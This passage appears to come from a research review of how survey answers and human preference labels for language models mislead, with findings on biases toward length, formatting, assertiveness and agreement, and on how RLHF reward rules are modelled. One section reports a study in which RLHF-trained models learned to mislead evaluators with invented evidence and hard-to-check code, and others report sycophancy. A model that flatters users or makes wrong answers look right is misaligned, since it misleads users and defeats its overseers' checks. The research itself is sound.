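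If the news is unfamiliar, the researcher can show it to a random half of the participants and ask everyone to guess how they would have answered had they been in the other half. The researcher can then check these guesses against the initial answers, which form an ordinary randomised experiment. Graham and Coppock did this with ten pieces of information and analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, which gave 20 comparisons. The direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of them, and the counterfactual format got it wrong in 3. In all 3, neither the guesses nor the experiment showed an effect distinguishable from zero.

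The score of 12 out of 20 probably makes the direct question look a little worse than it is. When an effect is close to zero, chance largely determines its direction in the experiment. The direct question also counts only how many people move each way, while the experiment takes into account how far they move. If six people each become one point more supportive and four each become three points less supportive, most people can truthfully say "more likely" even though average support has fallen by 0.6 points. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the answers about Cornish.

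The counterfactual format also produces errors. For Cornish, it gave a drop of 1.07 points among Republicans, about half the true effect, and a drop of 0.49 among Democrats, whose opinions had not changed. The guesses differed significantly from the experimental results in 6 of the 20 comparisons. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the result as a measure of what people *believe* the news did to their opinions.

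### One impression, several ratings

The *halo effect* is the influence of an overall impression, or of one quality, on ratings of other qualities. A student who likes a lecturer may give her high marks for clarity, organisation and even punctuality. But a correlation between these marks doesn't prove a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. Well-organised lecturers, for example, are probably clearer.

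Kahneman and Ritov's study of 37 public causes has this problem. They asked people how important each issue was, how much they would donate, how strongly they supported political action and how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing. Ranking the causes by average answer gave very similar results for all four questions. Kahneman thinks that people had one feeling about each cause and reported it on every scale. That may be so, but the rankings could also be similar because it is sensible to give more money to causes that matter more.

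In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson separated a halo effect from a real correlation by filming two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His mannerisms may have differed between the films, but his face and accent were the same. The students were not aware that how much they liked him had affected their ratings of these traits. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his accent and appearance had made them like him less.

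Some apparent halo effects come from how people answer questions rather than how things seem to them. Nicholson and colleagues found that people's ratings of a potential dating partner's looks depended on whether they shared that person's politics. Dislike of a party might make a face seem less attractive, or people might use the question about looks to express the dislike. Yair and Huber (2021), in *How Robust Is Evidence of Partisan Perceptual Bias in Survey Responses?*, repeated the study but also let participants express their political feelings through other questions, such as one about the person's moral values. The differences in attractiveness ratings shrank substantially. Much of the apparent halo effect was therefore probably response substitution, though the part that remained may have been sincere.

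Halo effects differ from attribute substitution mainly in degree. Someone whose general impression influences their rating of an accent still gives the accent some weight. In pure attribute substitution, they would give the target quantity no weight. Few experiments can tell a weight of zero from a small one, as the calculation about Tom W. shows, so the boundary is often unclear. The same difficulty arises when people rate AI outputs on several qualities at once.

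### When the scale suggests the answer

In 1999, Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate the size of a number on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). One group rated 9 and a separate group rated 221, and 9 got the higher average rating. Birnbaum proposed that each number brings its own comparison to mind, since 9 is large for a single-digit number and 221 is small for a three-digit number. If so, researchers who compare ratings from separate groups may be comparing answers to different questions.

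Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, suspected that the response scale caused Birnbaum's result. The instructions said "where 1 = very very small", meaning that a *rating* of 1 stood for very very small. But participants could easily have thought it meant the *number* 1, and that they should judge 9 among the numbers from 1 to 10. Nobody could make the same mistake with 221, which is not on the scale. In two experiments with 840 people in total, the researchers repeated Birnbaum's study and tried other scales.

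| Response scale | Average rating of 9 | Average rating of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, original instructions | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| Slider without numbers | 2.61 | 3.79 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 29 | 218 |

The slider positions corresponded to values from 1 to 10, which participants did not see. The original result replicated on the original scale but reversed on the other two. If the numbers 9 and 221 alone brought such different comparisons to mind, 9 should have been rated larger on every scale.

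Individual answers also support this. On the original scale, 60 of the 110 people who rated the number 9 gave it a 9. The other 50 gave it an average rating of about 2.6, almost exactly the average on the slider. Excluding all 60 slightly overstates the effect, since a few of them may have sincerely considered 9 a very large number, but only 4 of 113 people put the slider in the corresponding place. On the scale from 1 to 1,000, 53% of the people who rated 221 gave it a 221.

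The exact instructions also mattered. Leong and colleagues tried several other versions of the task on a scale from 1 to 10. Many people still rated the number 9 as a 9, but only the original instructions led enough people to do this for 9's average rating to exceed 221's.

Birnbaum's general warning still holds, however. Using only sliders, Leong and colleagues found that people gave 9 a higher average rating than 009 (2.43 against 1.94), although they are the same number. The zeros probably made people think of three-digit numbers. People even rated −2 higher than 2 (2.37 against 1.58), presumably because only −2 reminded them that numbers can be negative. A researcher who had checked only for confusion about the scale would have missed both effects.

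### Answers as actions

When an answer doesn't report what the researcher wanted to know, we usually call it an error, which assumes that the person was trying to report it. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a paper on public opinion research, argues that a survey is a very one-sided conversation in which the researcher chooses both the topic and the possible replies. It argues against treating surveys like a police radar gun, which shows a car's speed regardless of what the driver wants.

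The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use words to promise, greet and offend as well as to describe the world. Following Austin, the paper distinguishes the physical act of giving an answer from what the person means to do by it and from the effect it has. For example, an Alabama voter who ticked a box marked "more likely" may have meant to stand up for Roy Moore, but the effect was to add to a statistic that made Alabama voters seem to approve of sexual misconduct.

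Suppose a woman is so keen to vote that she speeds to the polling station, crashes her car and never gets there. A survey later asks whether she voted, and she says yes. Researchers often ask about voting to find out how seriously people take their civic duties, and for that purpose her false answer may be more informative than the true one. Similarly, Shino and colleagues found that some Republicans said they had voted in person when official records showed they had voted by post, a method Republican politicians had been attacking. The records are the better source for counting postal votes, but the false answers still provide some information about party loyalty.

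So an answer that is an error for one purpose can be evidence for another. The paper also questions whether researchers should always remove expression to get at people's "true" beliefs. It endorses an argument by Malka and Adelman, who ask why a belief that people conceal out of loyalty to their party should influence their behaviour more than the loyalty does. If loyalty also determines how people vote, a survey that pays them to be accurate may predict their votes less well.

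This is a good reason not to assume that people who give odd answers are confused, but it doesn't make the original measurement valid. If the 29% in Alabama were declaring their support for Moore, the figure doesn't show whether the allegations cost him votes. We also can't tell what people intended from their answers alone. Some of the 29% may have been joking, and others may really have become keener on Moore because they thought his accusers were lying. Even with the counterfactual format, the paper notes, people might use their answers to communicate how they think they *should* have reacted to the news.

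The idea that an answer is an action also suits some of these experiments better than others. The people who gave 9 a rating of 9 were trying to work out what the researchers meant, as people do in any conversation, but they were not sending a message. The students who ranked Tom W.'s possible fields of study had nothing to express and, if Kahneman is right, understood the question. If they would change their rankings when reminded how few people study library science, then their original rankings were errors by their own standards.

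## What preference labels for language models measure

When developers ask annotators only which of two chatbot responses is better, each annotator has to decide which qualities count and how much. Someone who always picks the friendlier response has not misunderstood the question, even if the developer wanted to know which response was more accurate or useful.

### What counts towards "better"

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, false statements and refusing a reasonable request. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

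This doesn't prove that people care little about facts, because an error nobody notices can't lower a score. The second group also agreed with each other less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a measure whose maximum is 1). Random mistakes in recording factual errors would make the effect of those errors on scores look smaller than it is.

Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA, each with a written justification. They searched the justifications for keywords and found words related to correctness in about 49%, coherence in 50% and length in 31%. Under the project's guidelines, length should not usually have affected the choice directly, except to break a tie.

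The keyword matches do not establish that nearly a third of the justifications broke this rule. The keywords for length include "detailed", "thorough" and "comprehensive", which an annotator might use to praise a response for being complete, which the guidelines allowed. The keywords for coherence include "bulleted" and "format", and the guidelines also allowed annotators to favour readable formatting. People may also be wrong about their own reasons, like the students who thought a lecturer's accent had made them dislike him.

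### Asking only about errors

Asking a narrower question may not stop tone and length from influencing the answers. Instead of asking which response is "better", developers could ask only whether a response contains false statements. Hosking and his co-authors tested this too, and knew of no earlier study of how tone affects people's judgments of text from language models.

The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Two other instructions asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers checked the responses for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table shows how many responses contained factual errors, excluding refusals.

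| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Researchers found more errors in the assertive responses than in the cautious ones, while crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers reported about 57% as many errors as the researchers in the cautious responses, but 9% as many in the assertive ones. The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

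The crowdworkers gave credit for tone even though they had a specific question to answer. Their instructions told them to judge each kind of error separately and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes for a typical pair. People without time to check every claim have to rely on something else, such as tone, and making the question more precise does not give them the time or knowledge to answer it.

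The trick items, which answered a different prompt, produced a similar result. Crowdworkers correctly marked them as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. This looks like a halo effect. However, whether the language was simple or complex made no significant difference to the number of factual errors that crowdworkers reported.

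The weakest part of the study is the researchers' own count of errors, because they knew what they were testing and the 300 responses were spread over five conditions, leaving about 60 for each. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore roughly seven responses. Still, tone would have left the crowdworkers unbiased only if the assertive responses contained less than a third as many errors as the cautious ones, and the researchers' count gives no evidence of that.

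The study provides much less evidence about how training on such feedback affects models. Responses that people rated as more assertive also got higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), but good responses may simply sound more assertive. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command, which was trained on preference scores by a different method. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and his co-authors trained no models themselves, so they call this evidence preliminary.

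### Formatting, confidence and length

Later studies have looked for the same kind of influence in the large datasets that developers use for training. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the ways paired responses typically differ. They then estimated how much each difference changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

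Three preference datasets come up repeatedly below. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where people enter prompts and compare two models' responses. HH-RLHF contains choices that crowdworkers made for the AI company Anthropic. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture different values.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
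|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These effects are large, but they are correlations. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so style may matter less where one response is plainly wrong. The category "expresses uncertainty or deflects" covers both an honest "I'm not sure" and a failure to answer, which people could dislike for different reasons.

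The result for sustainability shows that such a label can be misleading. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so the annotators seem to have been penalising irrelevance. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability, even when someone asks about it.

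People also tend to choose longer responses, though how strongly depends on the setting. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied votes on chatbots that search the web and found a length coefficient of 0.334. *SciArena* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.141 on a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, and cites 0.25 for Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that is one unit longer on a normalised scale, and otherwise equal, would win about 58% of the time on Search Arena, 54% on SciArena and 56% on Chatbot Arena.

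Some of this may be a preference for what the extra words contain. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the votes on scientific answers, accounting for each response's citations and its unique content, meaning how much it contained that the other did not. Length then had no detectable effect. A response with one standard deviation more unique content was 4.2 percentage points more likely to win.

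Overall averages can also hide the influence of length. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. This suggests little overall preference for length, but labelers could still have preferred longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

### Agreement with the user

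Many researchers have suspected that human feedback teaches models *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set, the model's judgments matched the majority of human raters 92% of the time.

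The first three columns of figures show how often the preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the other. The last two show the percentage-point difference between "more" and "less" for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | More | Equal | Less | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
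| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of that preference is harmless because it appears where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, people preferred agreement most strongly when users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships. A user might, for example, insist that a friend deserved to be humiliated.

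Bhattacharjee and her co-authors think the datasets differ partly because they ask for different judgments. A visitor to Chatbot Arena chooses between replies to their own message, so a reply that corrects the message is correcting them. A crowdworker for HH-RLHF only imagines having written the message, and annotators for Community Alignment may see their task as weighing values. This is plausible, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, which could also explain the differences. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to show the same pairs of replies to people in each of the three roles.

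### What a reward model learns from the labels

A reward model does not necessarily reproduce the mixture in its labels. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. They distinguished *target features*, which the developers wanted to reward, from *spoiler features*, which the model might reward by accident. They used a language model to record which features each text had, then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward with the others held constant.

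Harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before this training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence, a spoiler feature, fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So training on the labels taught the model much of what the developers wanted and made style less important, but style still affected the scores. If two responses differ only in eloquence, a bonus of 0.81 gives the eloquent one a 69% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula.

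After training, the reward model still preferred the rejected response in 26% of the pairs. The separate language model that had recorded the features agreed with people in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both times. People may have chosen badly or inconsistently in many of the disputed pairs, or the two models may apply a similar standard of helpfulness that people do not share. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone often increased the reward model's disagreement with people.

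Reward models can also exaggerate a preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. People slightly disliked the rewritten versions on average (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), but reward models tended to score them higher (+0.36).

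The data used to train these reward models suggest a reason. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Annotators may have chosen some of these responses because they were better overall, having come from a more capable model that also happened to use lists or technical terms. A reward model trained on these choices can't separate the effects of these qualities. In the rewritten pairs, the content hardly changes, so people have little reason to choose the version with more jargon, but the reward model still adds points for it. The reward models came closest to human preferences on structure, because people also preferred it.

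Changing the labels gives more direct evidence of their influence. Voters on Chatbot Arena often preferred a response with unsafe content to a refusal. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 such pairs, the score of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test. Random guessing would score 25%. The researchers found no detectable loss in the model's other abilities.

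### When assertiveness is cheaper than accuracy

Suppose annotators score a response as u = a + 0.5s, where *a* is its accuracy and *s* is its assertiveness. Response A has an accuracy of 1 and an assertiveness of 0, so it scores 1. Response B has an accuracy of 0.5 and an assertiveness of 2, so it scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Annotators therefore choose B with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, although A is more accurate. If they judged accuracy alone, they would choose A with the same probability.

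Suppose a reward model learns this score perfectly, and developers train a system that starts out writing responses like A. They have four units of effort to use. Raising accuracy by one point takes all four units, but raising assertiveness by the same amount takes only one.

| Where the effort goes | Accuracy | Assertiveness | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
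| Assertiveness | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A system that maximises the learned score puts all its effort into assertiveness, which triples the score and leaves accuracy unchanged. This happens only if a point of assertiveness takes less than half as much effort as a point of accuracy, because it adds only half as much to the score. If it took three units of effort, four units would add 1.33 points of assertiveness and 0.67 to the score, and improving accuracy would raise the score more.

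Training can also make the system less accurate, because more assertive responses may leave out correct qualifications or state guesses as facts. Suppose each added point of assertiveness lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. Adding two points then turns (1, 0) into (0.4, 2), which has a learned score of 1.4. Accuracy has fallen by more than half, yet annotators would still prefer the new responses about 60% of the time.

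Two things limit this process. A response can only sound so certain, and after that the system can raise its score only by becoming more accurate. Developers also usually penalise a system for moving too far from its starting point. But a system can become much more assertive before it reaches either limit.

### When the mixture does no harm

If two responses are equally assertive, the term 0.5s cancels, so people choose as if they judged accuracy alone. When assertiveness differs, the more accurate response gets the higher score unless the other is more assertive by more than twice the difference in accuracy. A developer who only wants to rank responses may therefore get the right order even though the labels reflect both accuracy and assertiveness.

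The mixture also preserves the ranking by accuracy when assertiveness rises and falls with accuracy. If every response has an assertiveness of 2a, the score becomes a + 0.5 × 2a = 2a. Responses with accuracies of 1 and 0.5 then score 2 and 1, so annotators choose the more accurate one 73% of the time instead of 62%, which makes the labels a clearer guide to accuracy.

But this depends on assertiveness being a sign of accuracy, and training can change that. The system in the example became more assertive without becoming more accurate, so its assertiveness no longer indicated its accuracy. Labels that are good enough to compare existing models may therefore be a poor target for training a new one.

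### Wrong answers that look right

The annotators in the example may see that B is less accurate and still prefer it. A system could also learn to hide its mistakes from them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

They trained models of about 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time, to do two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. People then had 3 minutes per question and 10 minutes per program to judge whether the output was correct, and they earned more for correct judgments. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct.

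| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on question answering and 18 on programming. Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' correctness rose little or, in the version that used votes from Chatbot Arena, fell by 1.8 points. After the models were trained, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers on the question-answering task. They would have accepted half by guessing at random, so the models' arguments had made them worse than chance at spotting these errors.

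The models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators thought of. The models got rewards for outputs that looked right to a hurried judge, so such outputs became more common, even though nobody had trained the models to deceive.

In the programming experiment, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so instead of using preference labels they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, and it agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself,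 caused the problem. The short time limits probably made it worse than it would be with patient experts.

Later research on sycophancy gives a more mixed picture of what preference training does. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, once the models had learned to imitate example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in another 4.

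This counts against the idea that models are sycophantic mainly because annotators reward flattery, at least for these models. It doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' finding, since a model can become better at defending wrong answers without agreeing with users more often. The labels are also not the only later source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points without further training.

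### Style that people want

Formatting and tone, which this report has so far treated mostly as contaminants, may be part of what people want from a chatbot. Someone following a recipe is better off with a numbered list than a dense paragraph, and someone in distress may reasonably prefer a warm reply. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's chatbot-comparison site, describes stylistic bias as hard to separate from genuine preference and attributes many such effects to ordinary human judgment rather than to annotators' mistakes.

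Some evidence suggests that preferences about format and length partly reflect what people want from a response. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, against the general trend, which looks like a difference in taste. On Search Arena, the coefficient for length was less than half as large for simple factual questions as for all prompts together. If people rewarded length regardless of the question, they would have rewarded it just as much on the factual ones. Such preferences belong in the label if a developer wants to know which response people enjoy reading.

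The reply is weaker when people value a quality because they mistake it for another. On Search Arena, for example, the number of citations that supported the claims they accompanied had a coefficient of 0.285, compared with 0.273 for the number of irrelevant citations. Users probably assumed, without checking, that the citations supported the text, since it is hard to believe that they want irrelevant ones.

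In *SciArena*, by contrast, where the voters were researchers, supporting citations helped a response (0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it (−0.154). These voters had each published at least two papers and had an hour's training, so they were probably better at noticing a bad citation. But they also asked different questions and saw responses in a standard format, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

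Rewritten pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues can show how much people reward a quality when the content stays the same, but not why they reward it. To find out why, a researcher could let people choose, tell them which claims are false and which citations are irrelevant, and then let them choose again. In the earlier example, B's share should stay at about 62% if people want assertiveness for its own sake, and drop to 38% if they had only mistaken it for accuracy.

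Pointing out errors may also make people care more about them. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers who checked responses for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. The researcher should therefore include pairs in which both responses are equally accurate. Accuracy then gives people no reason to pick either response, however much they care about it, so if they still prefer the assertive one, they probably like how it sounds.

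## When the learning algorithm assumes a different judgment

An algorithm that learns a reward from people's choices needs a formula linking the two, and that formula assumes people answered a particular question. With single chatbot replies, a designer can leave open what the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula measure. But a clip of a robot or a delivery van contains many actions, and the designer has to specify how the rewards for those actions combine into a score. If annotators judge the clips differently, the algorithm will misinterpret their labels, even if they labeled carefully.

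### Two ways to score a clip

Researchers call such a clip a segment. They usually assume that people judge a segment by its *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards in it. The main alternative is *regret*, which is how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − [return + V(end)]

V is the best total reward still obtainable from a given point. The sum in brackets is the best total the van can still reach, counting what it has already gained or lost in the segment.

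Suppose two vans start from the same place, where V = 8. Van A spends 2 on a road that leads towards the customer, while Van B spends 1 on a road that leads away.

| | Return | V(end) | Return + V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van A | −2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Van B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Van A has driven perfectly, while van B has lost 6 points that it can't get back. If annotators judge by partial return, they choose B with probability σ(1), about 73%. If they judge by regret, they choose A with probability σ(6), over 99%.

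Suppose annotators choose A because it was better driving, but the algorithm treats their choices as judgments of partial return. It then has to find rewards that make A's segment worth more than B's. The simplest way may be to give the penalized road a positive reward, even though the annotators only tolerated the penalty.

A system can still choose well despite this mistake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns the *advantage* of each action, which is its regret with the sign reversed, and treats it as reward. In the example, the learned rewards would add up to 0 for A's segment and −6 for B's. If both vans drive perfectly from then on, those totals stay the same for the whole journeys, while the true totals are 8 for A and 2 for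 B. The difference is 6 in both cases, so a system that maximises the learned rewards will still pick the better route.

However, this works only on the same map. Regret depends on where the customer is, so if the customer moves, the expensive road may no longer lead anywhere useful, and the learned rewards will be wrong. They also misrepresent what people value, since they make A's petrol look free.

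### Which rule people follow

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the regret model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and tested it with a delivery game. A van moves around a grid, and each step has a petrol cost. The van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the game. The researchers could calculate the return and regret of every segment because they had taught participants these values as sums of money.

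The researchers collected 1,812 choices from 50 people and measured how well each rule predicted them. The average loss (lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the probability given to the choices people actually made was typically about 57% for regret, 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret fits better than partial return, but neither fits closely.

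Partial return would have another problem even if people followed it perfectly. If two segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both returns by the same amount, so the choice between them stays the same. An algorithm therefore can't tell from the labels whether each step loses 1 point or earns 1 point, and if each step earns a point, the van does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that regret avoids this problem, because with unlimited labels that follow the regret rule, an algorithm can always recover a reward that leads to the same best behaviour.

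### Getting people to follow the rule

An algorithm that uses regret has to estimate V again whenever its estimate of the rewards changes. Partial return is simpler, and most existing methods use it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore asked whether people could learn to answer the question an algorithm assumes they are answering. They tried three kinds of change in the same delivery game.

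In the first experiment, the researchers showed one group each segment's return, another group its regret, and a control group neither. They asked everyone which segment showed better behaviour, without telling anyone to use the numbers. The experiment tested the idea only in principle, because a developer who could display the true return would not need to learn the reward.

The second experiment trained people to work out either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score" (return plus V(end), which ranks segments by regret when they start from the same place). People practised on twelve pairs of segments, with feedback, before judging fifty new pairs. A follow-up gave the same training, then moved people to a spaceship game with different penalties and rewards.

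In the third experiment, the researchers changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", which was meant to elicit partial return, and a third chose the path that "reflects better decision-making", which was meant to elicit regret.

The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule that the researchers were aiming for.

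| Change | People per group | Target rule | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39 to 43 | Return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | 9 | Return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

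Displaying the numbers and training people had clear effects. Changing the question had a smaller effect for partial return and no detectable effect for regret. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured how probable people's choices were under each rule.

The trained groups also answered a different question, so the effect of training can't be attributed to the lessons alone. For instance, the group that learned about partial return had to say which path had the highest score so far. Some of the improvement may come from that explicit wording, which would have meant little to people who had not learned the terms. A fourth group that received the lessons but answered the ordinary question would show how much the lessons contributed.

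Training in partial return carried over to the spaceship game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They were also less confident that they could work out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). Regret training also had less room to help, since untrained people already matched the regret rule 72.9% of the time. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

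With only nine or ten people in a group, a few unusual participants could noticeably change these percentages. The statistical tests compared several hundred individual choices, but choices by the same person are not independent, so the tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the experiment on wording. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. This may hide some of the benefit of the training, because the control group kept only its more competent half.

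### When a new question has the wrong effect

The effect of wording was even less predictable when chance affected the results. The researchers gave the delivery game tunnels that sent the van to a random location. A driver can then make a good decision and have bad luck, so regret has to measure how the decision compares with the best one available, regardless of the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, gives a high return but still counts as regret because it was a bad bet.

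A third rule, *change in expected return*, scores a segment by adding its return to V(end) and subtracting V(start). When outcomes don't depend on chance, this is regret with the sign reversed. When tunnels add chance, the rule also rewards luck, so it favours a van that came out near its destination even if entering the tunnel was unwise.

To elicit this rule, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Their choices matched the rule 69.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% in the control group. Another ten people answered the question about decision-making, which was meant to elicit regret. Their choices matched regret 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant. On the researchers' other measure, the question about where to start significantly shifted people's choices towards regret instead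 of the rule it was meant to elicit.

The researchers chose their wordings by proposing several and voting on them. Other wordings might work better, but experts on these rules could not reliably predict how people would understand a question.

### Better labels, worse rewards

Labels that match the assumed rule are useful only if they lead to better behaviour. In most of the experiments, rewards learned from the changed groups' labels produced near-optimal driving more often than those from the control groups' labels.

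The exception was training in partial return within the original game. People's choices matched the rule much more often, yet the learned rewards performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to the problem with constants. To learn whether each step loses or earns points, the algorithm needs comparisons in which one segment ends early, and the dataset had too few of the right kind. Adding 50 artificial labels for such pairs improved performance. The annotators had answered the intended question, but about segments that didn't give the algorithm enough of the information it needed.

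The regret group in the spaceship game had the opposite result. Its choices matched the rule no better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from its choices produced near-optimal driving more often. Either overall agreement with a rule doesn't fully capture which labels are useful, or the small samples made one of these results misleading.

### Does training people change what they want?

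If developers train annotators to give certain answers, the labels may no longer record what the annotators wanted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their values into a choice between two segments, and do not try to change the values themselves (the reward function).

In the delivery game, the researchers told everyone what petrol, coins and sheep were worth, and learning to calculate the score so far did not change those amounts. The choices of people trained in partial return fitted the regret rule worse than the control group's did, so training did not simply teach people the amounts more thoroughly. If it had, the trained groups' choices should have fitted both rules better.

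Outside the game, annotators don't receive a list of values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences on the spot from cues in the situation. If an annotator has no settled view about how a home robot should trade speed against noise, they have no fixed reward function for the training to leave unchanged. A lesson that repeatedly draws attention to immediate outcomes might then help create the preference that the labels record.

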